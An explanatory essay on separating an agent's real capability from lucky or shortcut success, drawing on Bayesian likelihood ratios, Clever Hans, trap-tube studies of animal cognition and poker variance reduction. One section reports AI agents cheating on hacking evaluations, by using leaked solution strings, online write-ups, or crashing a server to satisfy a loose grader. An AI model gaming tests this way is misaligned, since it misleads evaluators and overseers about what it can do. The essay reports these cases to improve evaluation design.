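# Telling an agent's capability from lucky success: choosing the observable and checking that it works

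## Capability, luck and the evidence that separates them

Researchers test agents (animals, people, or computer programs that act to reach a goal) to learn what they can do. But a test shows only behaviour, and an agent can succeed without the ability the tester had in mind. It may guess right, or succeed in a way the tester overlooked. Animal psychologists, medical statisticians and evaluators of AI systems have all had to deal with this problem, and their remedies share two steps. They choose to record something that capable agents produce often and other agents produce rarely, then run controls to check how often the other agents produce it.

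Suppose an experimenter hides a file in one of twenty folders on a computer and lets an agent open only one. A skilled agent could work out where the file went from the machine's activity logs. The agent opens the right folder, but it may have guessed rather than followed the trail in the logs.

One success doesn't show whether the agent has the capability. An agent that picks folders blindly will find the file one time in twenty. If the experimenter's set-up script wrote the file last, the right folder will have the newest date, and an agent can find the file by sorting the folders by date and opening the top one, without reading any logs.

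Real evaluations have had leaks of this sort. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, an agent must break into a software system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in late 2025 that agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file of Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. CAISI also found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5, and one of the older o3, solving a challenge using write-ups posted online.

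### Two kinds of luck

Here, a *capability* is an ability that produces success across runs and variants of a task, by the route the task's designer set out to test. A *lucky success* is a success that does not show the capability, either because chance produced it or because the agent took a route that does not need the capability. The word "luck" fits the blind picker better than the date-sorter, whose method works every time, but the date-sorter's success also depends on an accident of the set-up.

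Repeating the task reduces the effect of chance. The blind picker has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the file twice in a row, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding it three times in a row. But repetition won't expose a shortcut, because the date-sorter will succeed every time as long as the script keeps writing the file last. To catch the shortcut, the experimenter has to change the setup. If she resets the folder dates and leaves the logs alone, the date-sorter's success rate drops to 1 in 20, while the log-reader's stays the same.

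Some recent definitions of capability in AI research exclude lucky success more reliably than they exclude shortcuts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task once its probability of success passes a fixed threshold, to exclude "lucky guesses", but the date-sorter passes any threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires average performance to stay well above a baseline and survive small changes in the wording of the query and the prompt. The date-sorter would meet this requirement too, because its shortcut doesn't depend on the wording. To expose a shortcut, a variant of the task must block it while still allowing the intended method.

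Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports Mele's distinction between a simple ability, which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die evidently had, and an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. In a review of Ernest Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), Greco explains that Sosa defines an achievement as a success that comes from competence. A skilled archer can hit the target without this kind of achievement if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Capable agents can therefore also succeed by luck, so a run in which an agent sorted by date does not prove that it could not have read the logs.

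### Discriminators and controls

An *observable* is anything the experimenter records in a run, such as the folder the agent opened, the log lines it read first, its mistakes, or what it did after someone reset the dates. A *discriminator* is the observable and scoring rule that the experimenter uses to tell capability from lucky success. The crudest discriminator for the file task is whether the agent opened the right folder. If it did, we say the discriminator fires.

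How strongly a firing indicates the capability depends on two rates. The *hit rate* is how often the discriminator fires for agents that have the capability. If agents that read the log find the file in 60% of runs, because they sometimes lose track of it in a long log, the hit rate is 60%. The *chance floor* is how often the discriminator fires for agents without the capability. If they must guess at random among twenty folders, the chance floor is 5%. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the chance floor, which is 12 here.

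Nobody can read these rates off the one agent under test, so experimenters estimate them with other runs:

- A *null agent* is a program that certainly lacks the capability, such as a script that opens a folder at random. Its success rate is an estimate of the chance floor.
- A *negative control* is a run in which the discriminator should not fire, except by chance. The experimenter deletes the trail from the logs, leaves everything else in place and lets the real agent try. Its success rate should fall to 5%.
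- A *positive control* is a run with an agent that the experimenter knows to be capable, say a system administrator who does this for a living. The discriminator should fire. If the administrator keeps failing as well, the trail may be broken.
- A *sham control* copies every feature of the treatment except the one under test. Deleting the trail also makes the logs shorter, and that alone might change what an agent does. In the sham version the same script writes the same number of log entries at the same moment, but the entries lead nowhere.

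Controls go wrong too. A *contaminated control* shares, leaks or receives something it should not, for example when a null run starts on a machine where an earlier agent left its notes. Careful experimenters therefore run a *health check*, a test of the discriminator itself, before they trust its result for an agent.

### How much one success is worth

Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the weight of a single firing:

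posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate / chance floor)

The prior odds are the odds that the agent is capable before the run, and the posterior odds are the odds after the discriminator has fired. Say that one agent in five can follow the trail, which is odds of 1 to 4. A success multiplies these by 12 and gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Counting heads gives the same result. Of 100 agents, 20 are capable and 12 of those succeed; 80 are not capable and 4 of those succeed. So 12 of the 16 successes come from capable agents. (A failure moves the odds less. It multiplies them by 40/95, or about 0.42, and the probability falls from 20% to just under 10%.)

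If the script leaves its dates visible, about 30 of the 80 agents without the skill sort by date and always succeed. The other 50 guess, which adds two or three successes, so the true floor rises to about 40%. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, the posterior odds to 3 to 8, and the probability that a successful agent has the skill to 27%. An experimenter who still assumes a 5% floor will report 75%.

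Her null agent won't reveal the fault, because a script that opens folders at random doesn't use the dates and so still scores 5% on the faulty task. The negative control would have caught it, because agents that sort by date keep succeeding after the trail is gone.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same arithmetic to medical research, with a study's statistical power as the hit rate and its false-positive rate as the floor. Its worked example also uses 60% and 5%. A team scans 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. A positive result makes a link twelve times more probable, but the prior is so low that the probability rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. Ioannidis then assumes that bias turns a tenth of the would-be negative results into positive ones. This raises the hit rate to 64% and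 the floor to 14.5%, so the gain falls from twelvefold to 4.4-fold. The same thing happens in the file task if some log-readers also take the shortcut. Their hit rate rises to about 75%, but the probability after a success recovers only to 32%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, argue that Ioannidis's proof that most published findings are false is partly circular, because his model weakens the evidence of every study from the outset. They dispute his conclusion about the literature but not the odds formula, and Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, calls the two sides' methods practically identical. Similarly, a tester who assumes a high floor for lucky success will attribute most of an agent's successes to luck, so the floor needs to be measured.

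In the same exchange of papers, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. Replication is a demanding test in practice. They cite a survey in which only six of 166 gene associations studied three or more times replicated consistently. But Ioannidis's reply shows that, with prior odds *R* and bias *u*, the probability cannot rise above *R*/(*R* + *u*), however small the chance errors become. In the file task, repeated runs eliminate the 50 guessers but leave 20 log-readers and 30 date-sorters, so the probability that a remaining agent is a log-reader doesn't rise above 40%.

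### Why the final outcome often separates badly

Many evaluations score only the outcome, such as whether the agent found a file, took down a server or passed the tests. Outcomes are easy to check, but any method that produces the right one counts as a success, which raises the score an agent can get without the capability being tested. In CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, the agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability, but the grader checks only for an effect on the target server. One task called for a specially crafted request that would send the server into an infinite loop. According to CAISI, GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

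Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe such cases as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation". They found that successes of this kind made up at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, and 0.3% on Cybench. These averages probably understate the problem on particular tasks, since a few tasks had loopholes that several models found. Agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded, so the rate of success by pure chance was close to zero there and the risk came from shortcuts. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat on some of the hacking tasks.

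Outcomes can also hide a capability, which lowers the hit rate. An agent that works out the right folder from the log but then loses its connection scores the same as one that had no idea. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, addresses this by measuring each step of a task under three conditions: with the model's normal inputs, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false ones. If a model fails at a step in the normal condition but succeeds with correct inputs, the fault probably lies in an earlier step.

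A better discriminator for the file task would be positive only if the agent read the decisive log line before opening the folder. Another would be positive if the agent still found the file after the experimenter moved both the file and the trail but left the dates unchanged.

### Capability and reliability

A capable agent with a hit rate of 60% still fails two times in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents keep their abilities while they are not exercising them. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, for example, still has the general ability to serve. Failures also have causes other than incapacity. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and errors in parsing the answer, and so treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. It defines capability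 as a regularity that appears only over groups of similar tasks.

Reliability is a separate quantity, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits it into twelve metrics. To measure one of them, outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times, computes (2*p* − 1)² from the task's success rate *p*, and averages the results over tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. On the file task, the blind picker, which has no skill and succeeds 5% of the time, scores 0.81, far higher than the log-reader, which succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.04.

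Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general-assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and agents often solved a task on some attempts but failed it on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. They acknowledge that two benchmarks, each run with a single set of supporting software, are a narrow base. The distinction between capability and luck does not depend on their figures, though.

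This matters when choosing a discriminator because evaluators often summarise repeated runs by whether an agent succeeded in all of them. Requiring five successes out of five would reject the log-reader 92% of the time and accept the date-sorter every time.

### Wentworth's argument

Experimenters have the floor wrong without knowing it most of the time, if John Wentworth (2022) is right in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He once worked as a data scientist at a startup that compared versions of its sign-up pages and inferred from the click rates what users cared about. The server logs later showed that slow page loads mattered far more than anything on the pages. Some of the largest apparent effects had come from swapping two screens, which happened to hide the slow one behind an extra step. (He says in a footnote that he made up the story's numbers.) He says that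 the large majority of his experiments turned out like this.

He mainly criticizes the one-bit experiment, which answers a yes/no question and discards the rest of the record. If something nobody thought of can produce a yes, then a yes carries almost no information about the question the experimenter meant to ask. He recommends measuring many different things, in the hope that one of them will reveal the real cause. He borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, about an experimenter who tried to train rats to go to the third door from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where the food had been before. The experimenter painted the doors alike, changed the smells and covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the laboratory, but they could still find the old door. They were recognizing it by the sound of the floor, and he stopped them only by setting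 the corridor in sand.

In the comments under the post, one reviewer pointed out that the more variables one measures, the more likely some are to correlate by chance. Another reader argued for testing suspected causes one at a time in properly controlled experiments instead of trawling through data. Someone replied that the startup had run controlled experiments and everyone had believed in them. That commenter suggested using the mass of data to find a hypothesis, then publishing only a follow-up that tests the hypothesis as it was stated beforehand.

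The compromise seems right, and the rat story supports it better than it supports Wentworth's view. The experimenter got his answer by blocking one cue after another; recording more variables would not have been enough. The claim about "the large majority" of experiments rests on one person's recollection rather than a count. For agent tests, the sensible approach is to record much more than the outcome, search the record for possible shortcuts, and fix the discriminator before the runs used as evidence.

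Wentworth also holds that an experiment yields no information when everyone already knows the result, as with the pendulum in a physics class. The exception is that the pendulum can show whether the students have botched the experiment. Experimenters run positive controls for the same reason. They already know that the agent is capable, so if the discriminator doesn't detect the capability, they look for the fault in the test.

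## Clever Hans and the trap tube: two controls in animal testing

Feynman's experimenter found the rats' cue by blocking one source of information after another. Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, used the same method in 1904 on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans's owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years giving him elementary school lessons. Hans tapped out his answers with a forefoot, and appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely.

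### What the commission checked

In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether von Osten was using tricks, by which they meant "intentional influence or aid" from the questioner. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; English translation of the 1907 German book) reprints their report and an abstract of their records. While von Osten asked questions, each member watched a different part of him, such as his eyes or his right hand. The circus manager, Paul Busch, knew how trainers signal to animals, so he watched von Osten's whole body, and later watched another series alone. Nobody saw a signal, and Hans got nearly everything right.

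The commission also had other men ask the questions while von Osten crouched behind them, out of the horse's sight. Hans made very few mistakes. But he could see the new questioners, who knew the answers, so this control ruled out visual cues only from von Osten, the person under suspicion.

In a more relevant test, Schillings, a zoologist who had learned to work with the horse, told Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who had not heard the number, then came back and asked for a calculation with it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the result. The commission's members still found this surprising and thought Schillings's wording might explain the errors. When Pfungst later tested the horse's memory in a similar way, Hans gave two correct answers out of ten, and one of them was 3, a number he tended to tap whatever the question. Members of the commission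 may have heard Schillings's number and stayed where Hans could see them, but this isn't clear from the published abstract.

The commission reported unanimously that it had found no tricks, and it was probably right, because von Osten seems to have believed in his horse. It also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind, which many people took to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf explained afterwards that the commission meant only the signs that trainers use, which Busch would have noticed whether or not von Osten intended them. Stumpf suspected some sort of involuntary whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that Busch had missed.

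The weak point in the commission's method was that nobody had checked whether the watchers it relied on could detect a signal as small as a horse could use.

### Taking away the questioner's knowledge

Pfungst asked most of his questions in two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. In the second, for example, he tested reading by showing Hans number cards that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

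| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a given word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Together these come to about 92 correct answers out of 95 when the questioner knew, and 7 out of 100 when nobody did.

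The order of the trials matters as much as the totals. In one series von Osten asked about each card twice, first without knowing the number and then knowing it. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and then 8, 8 for a 4 and then 4, 17 for a 10 and then 10. A tired, sulky or inattentive horse would have failed in both conditions. All five of the blind answers that Pfungst prints from this series were also too high, as one would expect if the horse went on tapping until something told him to stop. (Later sections return to such behavioural signatures.)

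When the questioner knew the answer, a correct response had a likelihood ratio of about 1, in the terms of the last section, because a horse that could read and a horse that took the answer from the questioner would both give it. Thousands of successful demonstrations therefore couldn't show which explanation was right. In blind trials, where the questioner didn't know the answer, a horse that could read should have stayed near 98% correct, while a horse that depended on the questioner should have fallen to the level of guessing. The informative observable was therefore the change in accuracy when the questioner didn't know the answer. On Pfungst's figures for the number cards, each correct blind answer favours reading by about 12 to 1 (98/8), and each wrong one counts against it by 46 to 1 (92/2). Hans gave about 4 correct blind answers and 45 wrong ones.

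Even this control failed once, when Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates fell and Hans got 4 out of 14 right. The horse's keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays for those four dates, which were all close to the day of the test. With more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could answer correctly.

Von Osten had warned the commission that Hans would notice his master's ignorance and might play a prank. Stumpf also expected people to say that the experiments had spoiled a thinking horse, but he pointed out that Hans still did decimal fractions for von Osten as brilliantly as ever. The prank theory is harder to dismiss on the blind trials alone, because it predicts the same failures, but Pfungst's next experiments dealt with it.

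### Finding the signal

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people merely thought, and he ran his own control. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a path for it, all 28 answers were right. The control was contaminated, although its results look as clean as Pfungst's, because von Osten knew each time which outcome his theory required. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since a questioner who expected failure could cause it without meaning to.

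Pfungst then tested sight. He fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square, stood to one side and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans fought to see him, so Pfungst sorted the 102 trials by whether the horse had succeeded. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not. Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen him in the other 11, of which Hans got 18% right. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so the trials in which he saw the questioner served as a sham control, ruling out the discomfort of the blinders as the cause of the failures.

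Earlier trials with smaller blinders show how easily this could have gone wrong. Von Osten had cut the straps, and the blinders stood out from the horse's head, so Hans could perhaps see round the edge. Of 108 trials, Pfungst was sure in only 25 that the horse had seen nothing, and Hans got 24% of those right. In another 39 Pfungst could not tell, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made Hans right about 53% of the time while supposedly blind. One would conclude from this that he did not need to see anyone. Schillings had also got 50% with small blinders, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans could answer with his eyes covered.

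Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues used stopwatches to time the head jerk and the horse's stopping movement. Over 127 measurements, they recorded the stopping movement an average of 0.45 seconds after the jerk.

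Pfungst then controlled the answers with his own posture. When he bent forward, Hans tapped, whether or not anyone had asked a question. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20, and when he asked for 3 plus 4 but waited until the 14th, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 such trials with similar results. The prank theory can't explain why Hans's wrong answers matched the numbers Pfungst had secretly chosen.

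In the laboratory, Pfungst took the part of the horse. He tapped with his hand while 25 people, who did not know the purpose, each thought of a number. All but two made the involuntary head movement, which seldom reached a millimetre, and none worked out what he was watching for. So almost any questioner would have given the horse an involuntary signal, while the commission had been looking for a deliberate one from one man.

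### The trap tube

Pfungst's control worked because it made the two explanations predict different results. In the 1990s, psychologists devised the trap tube to test whether animals understand cause and effect. It shows how a control can fail to separate two explanations.

The animal gets a stick and a clear horizontal tube with food inside. A hole in the middle of the tube's floor leads to a small trap. If the animal pushes the food from the end farther from it, the food comes out at the other end. If it pushes from the nearer end, the food drops into the trap. An animal that foresees the fall will choose the correct end, but so will one that has only learned to put the stick in the end farther from the food.

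Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave the task to four monkeys for 140 trials each. Three stayed at chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and was right in 95% of the last 60 trials. To find out how, they moved the trap towards one end of the tube. The food could then lie between the trap and the middle, where a push from the end farther from the food would send it into the hole. Rb kept pushing from the farther end and succeeded in only 20% of trials. This is good evidence that Rb was following a rule based on distance, because a monkey that understood the trap would have pushed from the nearer end and got the food.

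Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, had more success. Two of their five chimpanzees learned the original task and then did well with the displaced trap. One made a single error, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. The researchers ruled out a distance rule and favoured the explanation that the chimpanzees understood cause and effect. Critics object that the early errors would also fit an animal that began with the distance rule and quickly picked up another. They add that a chimpanzee could succeed in both versions by always pushing food away from the trap, without knowing why that works.

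Reaux and Povinelli tried to settle the matter by turning the trap upside down, in experiments published in Povinelli's book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). With the hole in the roof, the food can't fall in, so the stick works from either end. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would now stop avoiding it, while one that followed a rule would keep avoiding it. Only one of their four chimpanzees, Megan, had learned the original task. With the trap inverted, she put the stick in the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

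### Trying the control on people

The reasoning assumes that anyone who understands the trap will choose an end at random once the trap is harmless. Nobody had checked this on subjects who certainly understood the trap until 2005, when a team of psychologists in California tested ten undergraduates using opaque plastic tubes with chocolates inside.

When the trap worked, the students made no errors in 50 trials that had a solution. When it was inverted and the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the farther end in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had done. The rule that Reaux and Povinelli applied to Megan would therefore imply that most of these students did not understand that things fall into holes.

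The students were simply choosing to push the food the shorter distance to the exit, which meant pushing from the end farther from the food. They had the same preference in tubes with no trap, where they chose the farther end in 16 of 20 trials. When the chocolate lay in the middle of a tube with harmless traps, the preference disappeared and they chose each end ten times. Twenty-four other students, who only saw diagrams of the tubes, chose the farther end in 88 of 96 cases with inverted traps. In Megan's tube the trap was in the middle, so pushing the food the shorter way also meant pushing it away from the trap, and her choices could not show which she was trying to do.

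The team also tested caution directly by showing students diagrams of a table where a person could pull in food with either of two rakes. One side had a hole, placed where the food should not reach it. In two versions of the problem, 15 and 16 of 19 students chose the side without the hole, and as many explained that this made losing the food less likely. They avoided the hole because they knew that food can fall into holes. Avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage, so a cautious person has no reason to stop.

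The inverted trap was a discriminator for *lack* of understanding, and it fired when an animal kept choosing the farther end. An animal that strictly followed a rule would make it fire in every trial, and the students made it fire in 90% of trials. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, so Megan's 39 choices are almost no evidence that she lacked understanding of the trap. They also don't show that she understood it, and the California team was careful not to claim that they did.

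The comparison is open to objection because the students had instructions and met each arrangement once, while Megan had 40 trials in which to discover that the trap no longer mattered. People might have grown indifferent with practice. But that possibility isn't enough to support Reaux and Povinelli's argument without some evidence that competent agents do become indifferent, and the only competent agents anyone had tested did not.

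Indifference to the hole would also have been doubtful evidence that the apes understood the task. Chimpanzees given a table with a harmless hole showed no significant preference between the rakes, which Povinelli and Reaux took as a sign that they had learned the look of the task. In the California team's own unfinished work, a cat avoided a working hole almost perfectly after ten trials and then ignored a harmless one. The original reasoning implies that this cat understood gravity better than a chimpanzee, and the team thought it more likely that the reasoning was wrong.

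The general remedy is to run a control on a population known to be competent before using it to conclude that others lack competence. This is a positive control for the control itself, and it resembles what drug trialists call assay sensitivity. It often requires few resources; in this case, a test with ten students and some chocolate exposed the fault.

### Tasks in which the wrong choice costs food

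*Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists the human failures among several problems with the trap tube. Small changes to the apparatus also have large effects, and many animals never learn to solve the task by any method. So besides the fault in the inverted trap, the basic task seems to have had a low hit rate, meaning that animals with some understanding could fail it.

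The two-trap tube addresses the first fault. In the version for dogs in *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, the food starts in the centre, with a working trap on one side and a harmless trap that looks like it on the other. The dog tilts the tube to make the food roll out. A rule based on distance doesn't help, because the food is equally far from both ends. Moving the food away from the trap doesn't help either, because there is one on each side. A dog choosing at random would get the food half the time and lose it the other half.

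An animal can still learn by trial and error which of the two traps to avoid, so experimenters need further tasks in which the traps look different. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton called the usual control "conceptually flawed" and instead gave a series of new tasks to rooks, which do not normally use tools. Seven of eight birds quickly solved the first two-trap task. The University of Cambridge's *And you thought bird brains was an insult* presents the results as evidence that rooks use more than simple associations.

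Other redesigns tried to raise the low hit rate. Mulcahy and Call, in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, tested ten apes on a modified tube because they suspected that apes failed partly from having to push the food away from themselves, which primates find hard. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, apes did better when the tube was wide enough to let them use the stick in another way, and such modified versions give the strongest evidence that apes understand the problem. Seed, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, removed the stick altogether. All eight of their chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials, whereas earlier studies had usually found only one or two that could. Much of the earlier failure apparently came from difficulty using the tool.

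A chimpanzee that learns the task in 40 to 100 trials may still have learned only a rule about what the trap looks like. One of the eight chimpanzees provided better evidence by going on to solve two further tasks that had no visual cue in common. The paper's title suggests a much larger result, but one animal is enough to show that a chimpanzee can do this, if its success was not chance.

Taylor (2020) reports that New Caledonian crows that had learned the trap-tube task also solved a table task that looked very different but had the same causal structure, which apes often fail to do. But the crows failed another tube task with two holes. Taylor asks whether they understood gravity or had only learned to keep food on an unbroken surface, which they can see.

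Those who doubt that animals reason about unseen causes mainly argue that success alone doesn't show whether an animal used such reasoning or only perception, since any animal that reasons about causes must also perceive objects and events. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that researchers wrongly assume a new task is familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it. In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020), Povinelli looks back over the twenty years since his book and finds the field stuck on conceptual problems. Seed (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, grants that learning from appearances could come very close to physical knowledge if evolution had prepared animals to notice the right features.

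This argument does not depend on the inverted trap, and it counts to some extent against treating success on a new tube as proof that an animal has a concept of gravity. But it also weakens the original negative conclusion. If an animal that learns only from appearances would pass these tasks as often as one that understands causes, it would also fail as often, so failure can't show that understanding is absent. The two-trap tasks can still test the narrower possibility that an animal's success depends on a particular rule, such as one about distance, that the experimenter has made useless.

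## Poker: removing the luck of the cards from a win rate

Clever Hans and the capuchin Rb succeeded in ways the experimenters had not intended. In poker, the main problem is chance. Good players win money in the long run, but a bad player with good cards often wins more than they do over an evening. Researchers who test poker programs have therefore developed precise methods for removing luck from a score.

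Studies of this problem mostly use heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Players may bet anything up to all their chips. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start every hand. Players usually express a win rate in big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100.

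### How many hands a win rate needs

The obvious discriminator, whether a player finishes ahead, works poorly over 1,000 hands. Suppose a player has a true edge of 0.05 big blinds a hand, or 5 bb/100, and her results have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand. Her edge is good. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that poker players regard 10 bb/100 as immense. But after 1,000 hands, the standard error of her average is 10/√1,000, or about 0.32 big blinds, which is six times her edge. She will be ahead about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a player with no edge. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, as poor as that of the inverted trap.

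More hands help, for the same reason that repeated runs help with a coding agent, but poker needs a great many. With *n* hands, standard deviation σ and edge δ, the standard error is σ/√*n*. By convention a result is significant at the 95% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting 1.96σ/√*n* equal to δ gives

*n* = (1.96σ/δ)²

With σ = 10 and δ = 0.05, *n* is about 154,000 hands. Even then, the player has only a 50% chance of a significant result, because her average will fall below her true edge half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, she would need about 314,000 hands.

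Because *n* is proportional to σ², cutting the standard deviation by 85%, to 1.5 big blinds, reduces *n* by about 98%, to about 3,500.

Professionals often settle for much less evidence. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) mentions a challenge match that one specialist won by 13.9 bb/100 over 15,000 hands. If σ = 10 bb per hand, that win rate is only 1.7 standard errors above zero.

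### Dealing the same cards twice

Duplicate dealing removes part of the noise. Two tables play the same deck with the seats swapped, so each side plays both sets of cards. In Ganzfried's example, a human with a pair of aces beats a computer with a pair of kings and wins $5,000. At the other table, the computer has the aces and wins $10,000 from another human with the kings. The computer played the deal better because it won more with the same cards, although the first table alone would suggest that the human had played well.

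Dealing the same cards at two tables doesn't remove all the luck. The players at each table may bet differently, so a hand may end in a fold at one table before the card that decides it at the other. Good players also bluff at random, and a bluff can happen to run into a strong hand.

The control depends on the two tables not sharing information. If the human with the aces tells his partner what he holds, the partner knows that the computer at his own table has aces, and can fold his kings. The partner could also learn which shared cards are coming. The humans would then win more without playing any better, and the score sheet would look normal.

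Ganzfried describes how the organisers guarded against this in 2015, when four professionals played the program Claudico at a casino in Pittsburgh. They paired the humans, put the partners in separate rooms and had them play the mirrored hands simultaneously. The prize scheme probably helped too, because each player's share depended on how far he finished ahead of the worst-performing human, so a tip to a partner would have helped a rival. The organisers separated the partners again in 2017 for the match against Claudico's successor, Libratus. The professionals studied and planned together throughout that event, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Sharing notes on how a program plays doesn't spoil the control, as long as nobody reveals cards his partner has yet to play.

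### Was the 2015 match a tie?

The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead of Claudico after 80,000 hands, a win rate of 9.16 bb/100. The margin was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and some accounts called the match a statistical tie. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, calls it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) also treats it as a clear loss for Claudico.

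Calling the result a tie seems wrong, because it is modest evidence that the humans were better and no evidence that the two sides were equal. If the significance test was two-sided, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 bb/100, and the humans' true margin could plausibly have been anything from about −2 to 20 bb/100. The result is four to seven times as probable if the humans had an edge of the observed size as it is if they had none. Had the margin held, at most another 34,000 hands would have made it significant.

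Libratus's win was harder to attribute to luck. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm report a margin of 14.7 bb/100, which would have a probability of 0.0002 of arising by chance if the hands were independent and identically distributed. That assumption doesn't quite hold, because the developers' software repaired weaknesses in Libratus every night and the professionals changed their play in response. But the margin is large enough to allow for some error in the assumption, and Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

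### AIVAT, step by step

Even with duplicate dealing, these matches took weeks. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that needs far fewer hands, the "action-informed value assessment tool". It estimates how lucky a player was at each point in a hand and subtracts the luck from her winnings:

1. For each card dealt, the evaluator estimates the value to the player of every card that could have come, and averages these values using the known odds.
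2. The luck is the estimated value of the card that came minus this average. The evaluator subtracts it from the result.
3. The evaluator does the same for each decision of any player whose strategy is known. If a program bluffs one time in three in some position, its choice is a lottery with known odds, just like a card.
4. The evaluator also replaces the final payoff with an average over all the private cards with which the known player could have made the same moves, weighted by their probability. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so he would have acted in the same way.

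A toy hand with one chance event shows how the subtraction works. The player gets a high card one time in four and wins 8 chips, or gets a low card and loses 2. Her true average is 0.5 chips a hand. The evaluator guesses that a high card is worth 6 chips and a low card −1, so the average guess is 6/4 − 3/4 = 0.75. A high card therefore counts as 5.25 chips of good luck, and a low card as 1.75 chips of bad luck. The correction subtracts 5.25 chips a quarter of the time and adds 1.75 three quarters of the time, so it averages exactly zero.

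Now suppose another evaluator gets the values backwards, with −2 for the high card and 2 for the low card. Its average guess is 1, so it adds 3 chips after a high card and subtracts 1 after a low card. This correction also averages zero.

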